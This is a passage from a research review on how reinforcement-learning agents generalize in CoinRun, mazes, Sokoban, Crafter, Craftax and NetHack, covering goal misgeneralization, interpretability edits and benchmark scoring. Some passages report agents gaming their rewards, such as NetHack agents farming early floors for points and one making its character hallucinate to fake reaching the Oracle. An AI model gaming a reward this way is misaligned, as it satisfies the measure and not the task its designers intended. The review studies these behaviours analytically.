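The 89 percent figure comes from repeated trials, and more trials would only measure the tested agent's preference more precisely. To learn what the next agent will prefer, a researcher has to train more agents. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior in several training runs, but a few runs can easily miss a less common goal. If one run in ten produces a different goal, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of ten runs will show it. If one run in 500 does, even 100 runs will miss it 82 percent of the time.

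Such rare agents seem to exist. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing well. The researchers looked for outliers among 22 measurements per agent, so they were bound to find some unusual results. But each test used 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is unlikely to be a measurement error.

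The experiments support the conclusion that agents trained on a yellow line in this game usually prefer a yellow gem to a red line, but not a general rule that agents put color before shape.

### Earlier goals and the features they share

Brown and Young found nearly the opposite in their own mazes, where shape usually counted for more than color. The preference also depended on the training object. An agent trained to find a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained to find a red diamond preferred red objects. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest influence of all. Brown and Young point to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify images by shape, but this can't explain why the two studies differ, because both used such networks. The studies did use different network designs and different-looking objects.

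Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The first goal still affected the agents' preferences after the second round of training. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the feature that was new. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent favored red more than before but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

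They explain this with a small model that tracks how much an agent values each feature. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the features that the object has, w holds ten numbers that training changes, and S controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how features affect one another. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches a fixed target, 1/τ:

w_new = w + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

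Suppose the target value is 2 and the agent learns all features separately and equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross then has a value of 1 because it is red, so it needs only 1 more, which red and cross share equally. Red ends up at 1.5, cross at 0.5, and diamond stays at 1. If the agent had started with the red cross, cross would have reached 1. So an agent that already goes to red things has little to gain from learning about crosses.

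The fitted model also gives each feature a strength, with cross at 8.9, red at 4.5, diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. These strengths are consistent with the different results for the red cross and the red diamond. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training goal, it predicted the choices of agents with two goals fairly well. Its average error (the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices) was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for a version that ignored the first goal and 0.38 for a model that treated all outcomes as equally likely.

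The order of training mattered less than these examples suggest. A version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well as the main one on the full data. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Averaging over many sequences can make up for that, but the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond comes from just two agents and might not appear in another run.

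### The actor and critic can learn different goals

Even a single CoinRun agent can contain two proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it walked through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell after it passed through. The actor's proxy goal was to move right, while the critic's was to be at the wall.

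This happened even though the actor and critic shared all their convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different things from the same experience. A plausible reason is that they have different jobs. Moving right is nearly always a good action in CoinRun, so the actor can do well without knowing where the level ends. The critic has to predict future reward, and the wall is an excellent sign that the reward is close.

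The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and critics may vary between agents. The critic that Hilton and colleagues studied did respond to coins.

### Inside a network with two goals

An agent might go to the wrong place because its network can't detect the right object. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* rules this out for one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances, they could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

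The agent was more likely to take the cheese when it was close to the corner or to the square where the two routes split. The straight-line distance from that square seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects the reward. But the two distances are closely related, and leaving either one out lowered predictive accuracy by less than a percentage point.

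A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable action where the routes split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information that affects the agent's choices.

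The researchers could also steer the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They set a number in one of these channels (channel 55) to 5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route. In mazes of 13 by 13 cells, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even with a probability of 0.695 at every step, an agent would follow a ten-step route without a mistake less than 3 percent of the time. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers didn't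 find.

They also tried to strengthen or weaken each goal. For the cheese, they recorded how the layer's values changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that change while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese and usually acted as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the change had no effect. For the corner, adding a similar change drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

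The edits thus act more like changes to what the agent sees than changes to how much weight it gives to reaching the cheese. The study doesn't identify which part of the network determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

### Plans in Sokoban

More recent work has examined the inner workings of networks that plan a route in Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies have a recurrent network, which keeps information from one step to the next and makes several passes over it before each move. They have no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure.

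In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes on the network to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These predictions formed connected routes and became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes agents that give themselves such extra time by pacing before they commit to a plan.

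Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network to favor the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases when moving on its own and 80.6 percent when pushing a box. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

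In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan is also visible without probes. In their network, a high value in a particular channel at a particular square means that a box there will move in a certain direction, such as left. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. When the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

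The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

This process also uses a proxy for route length. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, but the values in the plan channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network favors whichever route joins a box to a target first, which is usually the shortest because all routes grow at about the same speed. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They found the same main mechanisms in four other training runs, so these are unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

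They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The term seems fair for its route-finding. But neither Sokoban study trained agents in a setting where two goals earned the same reward, so these results show how a network can pursue a goal, not why it would learn one goal over another.

### Simplicity, timing or encoding?

The most direct evidence about which wrong goal an agent learns concerns the input encoding, because experimenters have changed it and seen agents' preferences change. Removing the maze textures altered how agents chose between lines and gems. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents became more likely to pursue the dish when more input channels showed it, even though the levels stayed the same.

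Simplicity is harder to test. Moving right seems simpler than finding a coin, but it is easy to call a goal simple only after an agent has learned it, which makes the explanation circular. A goal that looks simple to a person may also not be simple for a network. People see the yellow line as one color, while the network receives it as two channels. Simplicity therefore depends partly on encoding, so the two explanations overlap. Using Brown and Young's model to measure the strength of features in some agents and then predict what others will do may be a way to avoid the circularity.

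The main evidence that agents learn the goal with denser reward comes from Keys and Chests, where agents collected more keys than they could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were the less sparse goal. But an agent needs a key for every chest it opens, and in training keys were scarcer than chests. The agent collects a key before it opens a chest, but it need not collect keys much more often than it opens chests. Every key it met in training was also worth collecting, which could explain its behavior without reward density or timing.

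An experimenter could test timing alone by putting two worthless objects on the way to every reward, one near the start and one near the end, and swapping their artwork in half of the runs. If agents later preferred whichever object used to come first, regardless of how it looked, that would show that timing matters. Preferences varied so much among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents that each arrangement would need dozens of runs.

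## What does Crafter add?

Crafter separately measures each ability an agent has learned, such as finding water or mining a diamond. Altered versions of the game also measure how well the agent uses those abilities when objects look different or become rarer.

### A new world every episode

Crafter combines the researcher's starting seed with the episode number to get a new seed for each episode. The generator lays out the terrain using smooth noise, a random pattern in which nearby cells get similar values. Within each area it scatters objects evenly, so a tree is equally likely anywhere in a forest. More zombies appear at night, when the agent's view is also restricted and noisy.

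In the standard protocol, an agent trains for a million steps and plays each world only once. Its training score therefore measures performance on new worlds, so there is no generalization gap to measure unless the researcher changes the generator.

Many achievements depend on others. To mine a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Mining iron takes a stone pickaxe, and mining stone takes a wooden one. These dependencies run up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Other achievements, such as drinking water, need no tools.

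Hafner recorded 100 games by five people who had practiced for several hours. They mined a diamond in 12 percent of games. They ate a plant they had grown in only 8 percent, because a sapling can take hundreds of steps to ripen. In five games they unlocked all 22 achievements.

### Why rare achievements count for more

The Crafter score is a geometric mean of success rates:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

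Here s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once. Adding 1 to each rate keeps a single zero from making the whole score zero.

Suppose an agent has a score of 10 and has never mined a diamond. If it starts mining one in 1 percent of episodes, the diamond's term rises from ln 1 to ln 2, a gain of 0.69, and the score rises to about 10.35. If it instead increases how often it collects wood from 80 to 90 percent of episodes, that term rises from ln 81 to ln 91, a gain of 0.12, and the score rises to about 10.06. The average reward would increase more with the wood (0.1 points per episode) than with the diamond (0.01).

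Hafner chose this formula to favor agents that explore widely. It can rank agents differently than average return does. Rainbow, a Q-learning method, had a higher average return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a slightly lower score (4.3 against 4.6). DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practices inside it, scored 10.0, and the human players scored 50.5. The agents' success rates cover every training episode, including the earliest, so the score also depends on how quickly an agent learns.

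Stanić and colleagues, who created CrafterOOD, a set of altered versions of the game, print the formula without the final −1. If their code also left it out, their scores are one point higher than Hafner's formula would give and can't be compared directly with his.

### Objects with a new look

In the appearance test, Stanić and colleagues mixed the usual look of common objects with three alternatives during training, then tested agents on the alternatives alone. The basic agent was PPO with a small convolutional network and no memory. They compared it with several others, including an "object-centric" network that divides the picture into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. Each score below is an average over ten runs:

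| Share of each alternative look in training (%) | Basic agent, training | Basic agent, test | Object-centric, training | Object-centric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

The basic agent coped well when each alternative made up 16 percent of the objects, but its test score fell as the alternatives became rarer. Even a 1 percent share helped the object-centric network, which scored 9.3. These rare examples helped agents keep using skills they already had, whereas in CoinRun, displacing the coin in 2 percent of levels changed which goal agents pursued.

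The basic agent's last two rows are identical, including the published standard deviations, which may be an error. A larger network without memory also has the same average scores in both rows, while the other four networks lost between 1.2 and 2.4 points when the alternatives were removed from training. The paper has at least one other slip, in the object-number test, where it lists an average of 9.1 for one network although the eight scores behind it average 10.2. So it is unclear whether seeing the alternatives 1 percent of the time helped the basic agent.

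The basic agent probably still recognized some of the altered objects, though Stanić and colleagues say that agents with no experience of the new looks rely on chance or on objects that haven't changed, such as water. Chance can't explain much of a score of 7.3, since random play scores 1.6 in the ordinary game, and an agent that couldn't recognize trees would struggle to get wood, which every tool requires.

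### More zombies and fewer cows

In the object-number test, the easiest worlds have about 764 trees, 100 cows and 3 zombies. The hardest have 52 trees, 6 cows and 60 zombies. When agents trained in the easiest worlds were tested in the hardest, their scores fell from 14.6 to 3.0 with the basic network and from 17.8 to 4.9 with the object-centric one.

Nobody trained an agent in the hardest worlds, so it is unclear how much of that drop comes from their difficulty. The effect of difficulty can be estimated for ordinary worlds. Basic agents trained in the easiest worlds scored 13.1 there and 8.8 in ordinary worlds, a fall of 4.3 points. Agents trained in ordinary worlds scored about 10.3 in those worlds, so about 2.8 points of the fall came from the difficulty of ordinary worlds and only about 1.5 from having trained in the easiest ones. These figures are rough, because two sets of ten runs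 in the same easiest worlds averaged 13.1 and 14.6.

The object-centric network did better in ordinary worlds after training in the easiest ones, scoring 12.8 compared with about 11.3 after training in ordinary worlds. An agent with only a million training steps probably learns more where wood is plentiful and zombies are rare.

Across all eight pairs of training and test worlds, the object-centric network averaged 11.1 in the test and the basic one 9.1. The object-centric network had the best test score in seven of the eight pairs. The term "object-centric" is a little imprecise. In a related network that Stanić and colleagues examined in more detail, patches 16 pixels wide, or about two cells, worked best, so one patch could contain several objects. When that network had to find objects from single pixels, its score in the ordinary game fell from 10.0 to 6.9.

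### Tuning and the on-screen inventory

Stanić and colleagues also found that tuning alone could more than double PPO's score. Hafner had run PPO with settings chosen for Atari and got 4.6. Stanić and colleagues used the same network with better settings, including a different discount factor and batch size, and got 10.3, slightly above DreamerV2. A new method that scored 9 would therefore nearly double Hafner's PPO result but fall short of the tuned one. Training the tuned agent for 20 million steps raised its score to 29.1.

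The other confound is the inventory display, which lets an agent without memory see whether it already has a pickaxe. Crafter is supposed to test memory, because the agent sees only a small part of the world and must build tools in the right order. When the experimenters removed the display, the basic agent's score fell from 10.3 to 6.9, and the score of an agent with memory (a recurrent network) fell from 10.4 to 7.7.

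A good Crafter score is therefore weak evidence of memory. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because removing the display seems to have hidden the agent's food and water levels as well as its tools. Agents may have lost some of the points because they could no longer observe their water level and so drink when they needed to.

### Craftax, a faster successor

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run on a graphics processor alongside the agent's training, which made it up to 250 times faster. In this version, Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent reached about 90 percent of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes. Most of the game's apparent difficulty had come from the million-step limit.

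Craftax is a much harder game than Crafter, with nine generated floors, 65 achievements and a final boss. The effects of its colored potions change every episode, so an agent has to test them and remember the results. Harder achievements earn up to 8 points each, and the maximum reward is 226. When every achievement was worth 1 point, agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died there.

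Matthews and colleagues used Craftax to test methods that choose training levels by estimated regret. After a billion steps, only ordinary prioritized level replay clearly beat training on random levels. Its robust version and most forms of ACCEL did about as well as random levels, and one form of ACCEL did worse. These results are compatible with the success of regret-based training in the cheese mazes, because that test used levels that were rare in training, while the Craftax agents were tested on ordinary ones.

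### What a critic learned about diamonds and death

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), Naderi, Akherati and Chen examined what a PPO agent's critic had learned in Craftax-Classic. The agent had no memory, and they studied it after 10 billion training steps, 10,000 times the standard amount. Its success rates would give a Crafter score of about 87. The agent received the objects and inventory as numbers instead of images, so they could change one item without changing anything else.

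The researchers swapped the inventories between an early and a late moment in each of 10,000 episodes. In 89.1 percent of episodes, the critic predicted a lower value for both moments when they had the late inventory. It was using the inventory to estimate how many achievements remained. This is clearer evidence than removing the whole display, because the swap left the food and water levels unchanged, but it concerns the critic's predictions and not the actor's choices.

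Next, Naderi and colleagues took moments just before the agent mined a diamond and removed the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6 percent of 3,483 cases, the critic gave the highest value to having both, compared with 25 percent for random rankings. The equivalent figure for iron and a stone pickaxe was 87.7 percent. They conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. The tests show that it learned which combinations lead to reward, but not that it can predict what the world will look like next, as a full model would.

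The agent also died in lava in 69 percent of episodes. Just before entering the lava, it was almost always short of food, water or energy, and its predicted value was usually negative. Losing health reduces the agent's reward, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. The agent can earn the lost reward back by regaining health, but that later reward is discounted, so an agent with few achievements left can get more reward by dying. When the experimenters trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for death, this behavior stopped, and the agent mined diamonds and ate plants more often. The original reward favored the lava deaths, so goal misgeneralization doesn't explain them. The experimenters did only one training run with each version of the reward.

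### Learning the world without its rewards

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether curiosity alone can teach an agent enough about Craftax-Classic to play it well. Agents explored the game for 5 million steps and were rewarded for behavior such as finding situations they predicted badly, while a network learned to model the game. The researchers then trained a new actor inside that model to pursue the game's usual rewards.

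The best of these actors reached 51 percent of the return of an agent trained on the task from the start. In simulated body-control tasks, several reached 100 percent. The best results in Craftax-Classic came from models that had to reconstruct the picture. Reconstruction may have forced them to keep details such as the inventory icons, but the study didn't test that explanation.

### Programs and language models

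Neural networks trained on the full Craftax game have made slow progress. As of November 2025, the best agent averaged 18 percent of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025). In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no algorithm trained on the game was known to have got past its first four levels.

A program written by AI coding agents has since gone much further. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had the agents repeatedly edit a program that plays the game by itself. When the agents received only results from whole episodes, the program reached the last floor in 0.29 percent of new worlds. With more detailed feedback, including tests from saved points in the game, it reached the last floor in 50.5 percent of 2,048 new worlds and had an average return of 167. A later version beat the boss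 in 28 percent.

Among 15 edits to the program, those that most helped it reach the next floor tended to hurt its chances of reaching the last one (a rank correlation of −0.71), for example because it arrived with too little health or equipment. Gallego also had coding agents write software that adapts the program to new tasks, such as visiting certain floors in order while keeping some coal. The agents developed this software on tasks with two to four stages, and it succeeded on 67 percent of tasks with seven or eight. These results show how well code can generalize to new worlds, but they aren't directly comparable with those of trained networks, because the coding agents could read the game's source code.

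Language models can also play Craftax directly, and their scores depend heavily on the format it is shown in. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with three formats. The model earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward with a grid of text symbols, 3.7 percent with images and 0.3 percent with the game's original text descriptions. With the grid and the most reasoning, it reached 15.8 percent. Each figure is an average of only five episodes. The stronger GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4 percent in a single episode. These models had a system that stored their plans and gave advice about each floor, so the scores don't measure unaided play.

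Crafter scores for language models need similar care. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses BALROG, a standard test suite that describes Crafter's surroundings in words. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) gives its agents a richer description and the full history of the episode. It also reports the fraction of the 22 achievements that an agent unlocks, which differs from Hafner's score. An agent that unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and no others gets 50 percent by that measure but only about 9 by Hafner's.

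## What does NetHack add?

NetHack is much richer than Crafter or the Procgen games, and agents that play it also generalize better when they train on more seeds. But so much varies at once that it is hard to tell why an agent does well or badly. Until recently, agents also rarely got past the first few of its 50 or more floors, so most experiments only cover the early game.

### Seeds and characters

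NetHack generates the layout of each floor, the monsters and items on it, and the location of landmarks such as the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth floors.

Researchers can choose the seed, but it determines less in NetHack than in Procgen. The game builds each floor when the player first reaches it, using the same stream of random numbers that decides the outcomes of fights. Two agents with the same seed start on identical floors, but once they act differently, the floors below may differ.

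The researcher can also fix the character. There are 13 roles, five races, three moral alignments and two genders, which affect the starting equipment and which monsters are hostile. Küttler and colleagues trained agents with four characters for a billion steps each. In one task, the agent had 1,000 steps to find the stairs down from the first floor. In another, its reward was the increase in the game's own score. These are averages over five runs:

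| Character | Found the stairs (%) | Score | Floor reached in the score task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77 | 748 | 5.4 |
| Valkyrie | 75 | 573 | 4.8 |
| Wizard | 80 | 314 | 3.5 |
| Tourist | 50 | 11 | 1.1 |

The character can change whether a method seems to work. When the researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, the valkyrie's success at finding the stairs rose by 16 percentage points and the wizard's fell by 13. In a task that rewarded eating, the monk and the tourist could eat the food they started with, while the valkyrie had to learn to hunt and survived the longest.

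### Training on limited seeds

Küttler and colleagues trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 other seeds, using the stairs and score tasks. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those seeds but badly on new ones. Test performance rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and the gap between training and test performance had become narrow by about 1,000 seeds.

That is fewer than the 10,000 levels that agents needed in some Procgen games, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. NetHack's random rolls make it harder to memorize a sequence of moves, because the same moves can turn out differently if anything earlier in the game has changed. The agents also received the map as symbols, so they didn't have to learn to recognize objects from pixels. The stairs task ends on the first floor, so it tests only whether agents can cope with new first floors. As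 in Procgen, if the amount of training stayed the same, more seeds meant less practice on each.

### Small tasks from the same parts

MiniHack, the suite of smaller tasks set in NetHack's world, lets researchers isolate one ability. *LuckyMera* (2023), which describes a toolkit for building NetHack agents, divides such tasks into two main kinds. In navigation tasks the agent has to reach a certain place, while skill tasks require something more complicated, such as using a potion or choosing the right armor.

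An agent that keeps dying on the fourth floor of the full game may not recognize a dangerous monster, may have poor armor, or may have run out of food. In MiniHack, a researcher can put the agent in a room with that monster and vary only the armor. But an agent may learn a skill in a single room and still fail to use it in a long game, where it has to notice that the skill is needed.

### The full moon

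In 2024, Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk found that a trained NetHack agent that normally scored about 5,000 points was suddenly scoring about 3,000. Going back to earlier versions of their code and software didn't help. The score had dropped because there was a full moon, which NetHack detects from the computer's clock, and the agent's training data contained no games played at full moon.

A full moon makes the game slightly easier, if anything, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, a full moon adds one to the character's base Luck, a hidden number that influences many random events, and the game opens with the message "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." It also makes werecreatures more likely to appear in animal form. The unfamiliar message may have confused the agent, or the change in Luck may have led it into situations it hadn't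 learned to handle. An experimenter could test these explanations by showing the message on an ordinary day or hiding it at full moon.

The clock affects the game in other ways too, even when the seed is fixed. Friday the 13th lowers Luck by one. Between midnight and 1 a.m., undead monsters do twice as much damage. NetHack counts the moon as full for three or four days a month and checks the date only when a game starts or resumes. The same agent could therefore get different scores on the same seeds on Monday and on Thursday, and an overnight evaluation mixes several conditions.

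Setting the clock to a fixed date makes results comparable, but it doesn't teach the agent to cope with other dates. The dates have to vary in training for the agent to learn that, just as the coin's position has to vary in CoinRun. More recordings from the same few days probably wouldn't have helped much.

Küttler and colleagues removed another hidden variable by turning off a NetHack feature that can save a dead character's remains for a later player to find. With the feature on, one agent's death could change another agent's game.

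### What the agent can't see

An agent may also fail because the software that connects it to the game leaves out information it needs. The 2026 ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* pointed out that many agents can't read the game's menus, which players use to cast spells or pick items from a pile. These agents often can't tell whether a menu is open, so an agent that tries to walk may choose a menu item instead.

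Many agents can't see what they are carrying. When an agent decides to throw something, the game prompts for an item and lists letters such as "abh". The agent then has to match those letters to its inventory, which is very hard to learn by trial and error.

The article proposes several changes:

- The agent sees the contents of any open menu and has actions for choosing the first option, the second option and so on.
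- When the game asks for an item, the agent sees descriptions of the possible items and chooses among them in the same way.
- The agent always sees its inventory, with the text divided into words from a list of 3,000 that are common in NetHack.
- The agent is told its role, race and alignment throughout the game.

The researchers built small MiniHack tasks to check the first three. In one, the agent had to pick up the right gem from a pile of two in random order. In another, it started with a ring that protected it from either fire or cold, and had to choose between fiery and icy enemies. Agents with the changes learned these tasks. But in the full game, all the changes together only modestly increased how much of the dungeon a PPO agent explored. Better access to information evidently wasn't enough to overcome the game's other difficulties.

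Limits like these can be mistaken for failures of representation. Suppose a linear probe on an agent's network does no better than chance at identifying which ring the agent is wearing. If the agent's input never included its inventory, even a perfect network could only guess the ring from indirect clues, so the probe's result wouldn't show that training failed to produce a feature for rings.

The available actions also affect what an agent learns. In Küttler and colleagues' main experiments, agents could move, search, kick and eat, but not drink potions or put on armor. An agent that can't drink potions gains little from learning what they look like. So before blaming the network for something an agent hasn't learned, a researcher should check that the network receives the relevant information and that the agent can act on it.

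Language models have similar problems. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the text screen showed an open door as a dash, a symbol also used for walls. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a route-planning program that treated the door as a wall, so the agent decided there was no way out and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program got stuck at the same door, but the agent used the game's travel command to get past it and finished with 15,718 points, nearly all of them earned afterwards. The difference in score is little evidence of how well either model plans, since one misread symbol ended the first agent's progress.

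A model can also know a fact and fail to act on it. *BALROG* (2024) tests for this by asking language models questions, such as whether eating rotten food has consequences, and then checking whether they avoid the mistake when they play.

### A score that rewards staying near the entrance

Winning is too rare to be a useful training reward, so researchers have mostly used the game's score. The score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2021 competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early floors and killed monsters. New monsters continue to appear there, so an agent can keep earning points without the risk of going deeper.

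The reward itself favored staying, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. For the same reason, a shallow depth is weak evidence of poor skill. An agent that stays on the third floor may be unable to survive on the fourth, or it may have no reason to go there.

The ICLR Blogposts article proposes rewarding the agent for each new square it sees. The dungeon has a limited number of squares, so an agent would eventually have to explore all of it to earn more. The researchers found that agents with this reward went deeper. In the 2020 experiments, though, the same kind of reward made little difference to depth. The monk reached floor 5.3 on average, compared with 5.4 when trained on score, but its score was only half as high, apparently because it fought less.

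A more specific reward can go wrong too. When Küttler and colleagues rewarded agents for finding the Oracle, only one valkyrie reached it, by luck. *AI Finds A Way* describes a later agent that got the reward without going near the real Oracle. It made its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look, until something on the screen looked like the Oracle.

*BALROG* evaluates agents using records of human games. It estimates how likely a human player was to win after reaching the same experience level and floor as the agent. This measures progress better than score does, but it changes too rarely to train an agent on. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that depth alone can mislead, since players may go back up or enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines.

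### What recordings of play can teach

The human games come from the collection that *Dungeons and Data* (2022) introduced. It also includes games by AutoAscend, the best hand-written program in the 2021 competition. An agent that imitates recordings can learn tactics it would almost never discover by acting at random.

Learning from recordings helps a good deal in the early game. The agent in the full-moon incident was trained this way and usually scored 5,000 points, several times what the 2020 agents scored, although the conditions differed. Larger networks and more recordings have raised these agents' scores further, but scale alone has not been enough to match AutoAscend. In the 2020 experiments, where agents learned by playing, a larger final layer improved the score but didn't help agents find the stairs.

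An agent that matched AutoAscend would still be far from winning, because AutoAscend struggled to get beyond the early stages. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools for learning from NetHack recordings, scales scores so that 100 is AutoAscend's average, which is a reasonable target for an imitator. *Katakomba* also recommends reporting the floor on which the agent died, because this measures progress toward finishing the game better than the score does.

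### How far do the strongest agents get?

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026. It won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven valkyrie, after 37,140 turns. The model wrote the software that connected it to the game, including programs for tedious tasks and files that served as its memory. It could also consult the game's source code. The win therefore shows what a strong model can do with good tools and a great deal of prior knowledge, but it isn't evidence about what an agent learns from playing generated levels.

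Most strong models do much worse. Singh and colleagues gave six models the same character, a dwarven valkyrie, and had each play ten new games per round for 41 rounds. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each model could revise its notes and programs between rounds. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five. Claude Opus 5's rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. The small network that played a valkyrie in 2020, with no prior knowledge of the game, averaged 573, though under different limits on playing time.

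These averages are unstable. In Claude Opus 5.5's eleventh round, three of the ten games supplied 69 percent of the points. Every round also used new seeds, so a model's score could rise because the games were easier. Comparisons between models in the same round are fairer, since all six played the same ten seeds. Küttler and colleagues asked for 1,000 test games, but that is expensive with language models. *AutoMem* (2026), which trains a language model to manage its own memory, uses five test games, so few that one lucky game can determine which method looks better.

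Programs without a language model or neural network had won NetHack before. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) counts two earlier wins by bots, both on an older version of the game. One bot predicted the game's random numbers. According to the paper, all the earlier wins, including GPT-6 Astra's, relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

The software-testing company Antithesis built a system that searches for a winning path through a given seed, and it finds one within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of seeds. This is a different task from playing an unfamiliar dungeon once, where a single mistake can end the game. Küttler and colleagues' test rules forbid an agent to save a game and return to it after a mistake. They would consider NetHack solved when a trained agent wins ten games in a row on unseen seeds with random characters. GPT-6 Astra won one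 of three attempts with a valkyrie, which is well short of that standard.

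## Which findings have been repeated elsewhere?

Researchers have found in many settings that agents trained on more levels do better on new ones. The findings about goals, interpretable features, and the actor and critic come almost entirely from Procgen games or close copies of them.

A finding can be repeated in four ways, and each rules out a different kind of error. If another group runs the same experiment and gets the same result, luck and coding mistakes become less likely explanations. If the effect appears in another game of the same suite, it can't come from one game's generator, though all 16 Procgen games share a picture size, a set of actions and deterministic rules. An effect that also appears in another suite doesn't depend on those shared features. If it appears in another kind of model, such as one that predicts pictures instead of choosing actions, it probably isn't specific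 to game-playing agents. If an effect has appeared in several suites but nobody has rerun the original experiment, the effect is well supported but its exact size is not.

### MiniGrid and Mario

Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, found that 1,000 training levels were enough to close most of the gap in four MiniGrid tasks. In two, the agent crosses a series of rooms, and in the other two it has to get past locked doors to reach a ball. Agents needed more than 10,000 levels in two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber.

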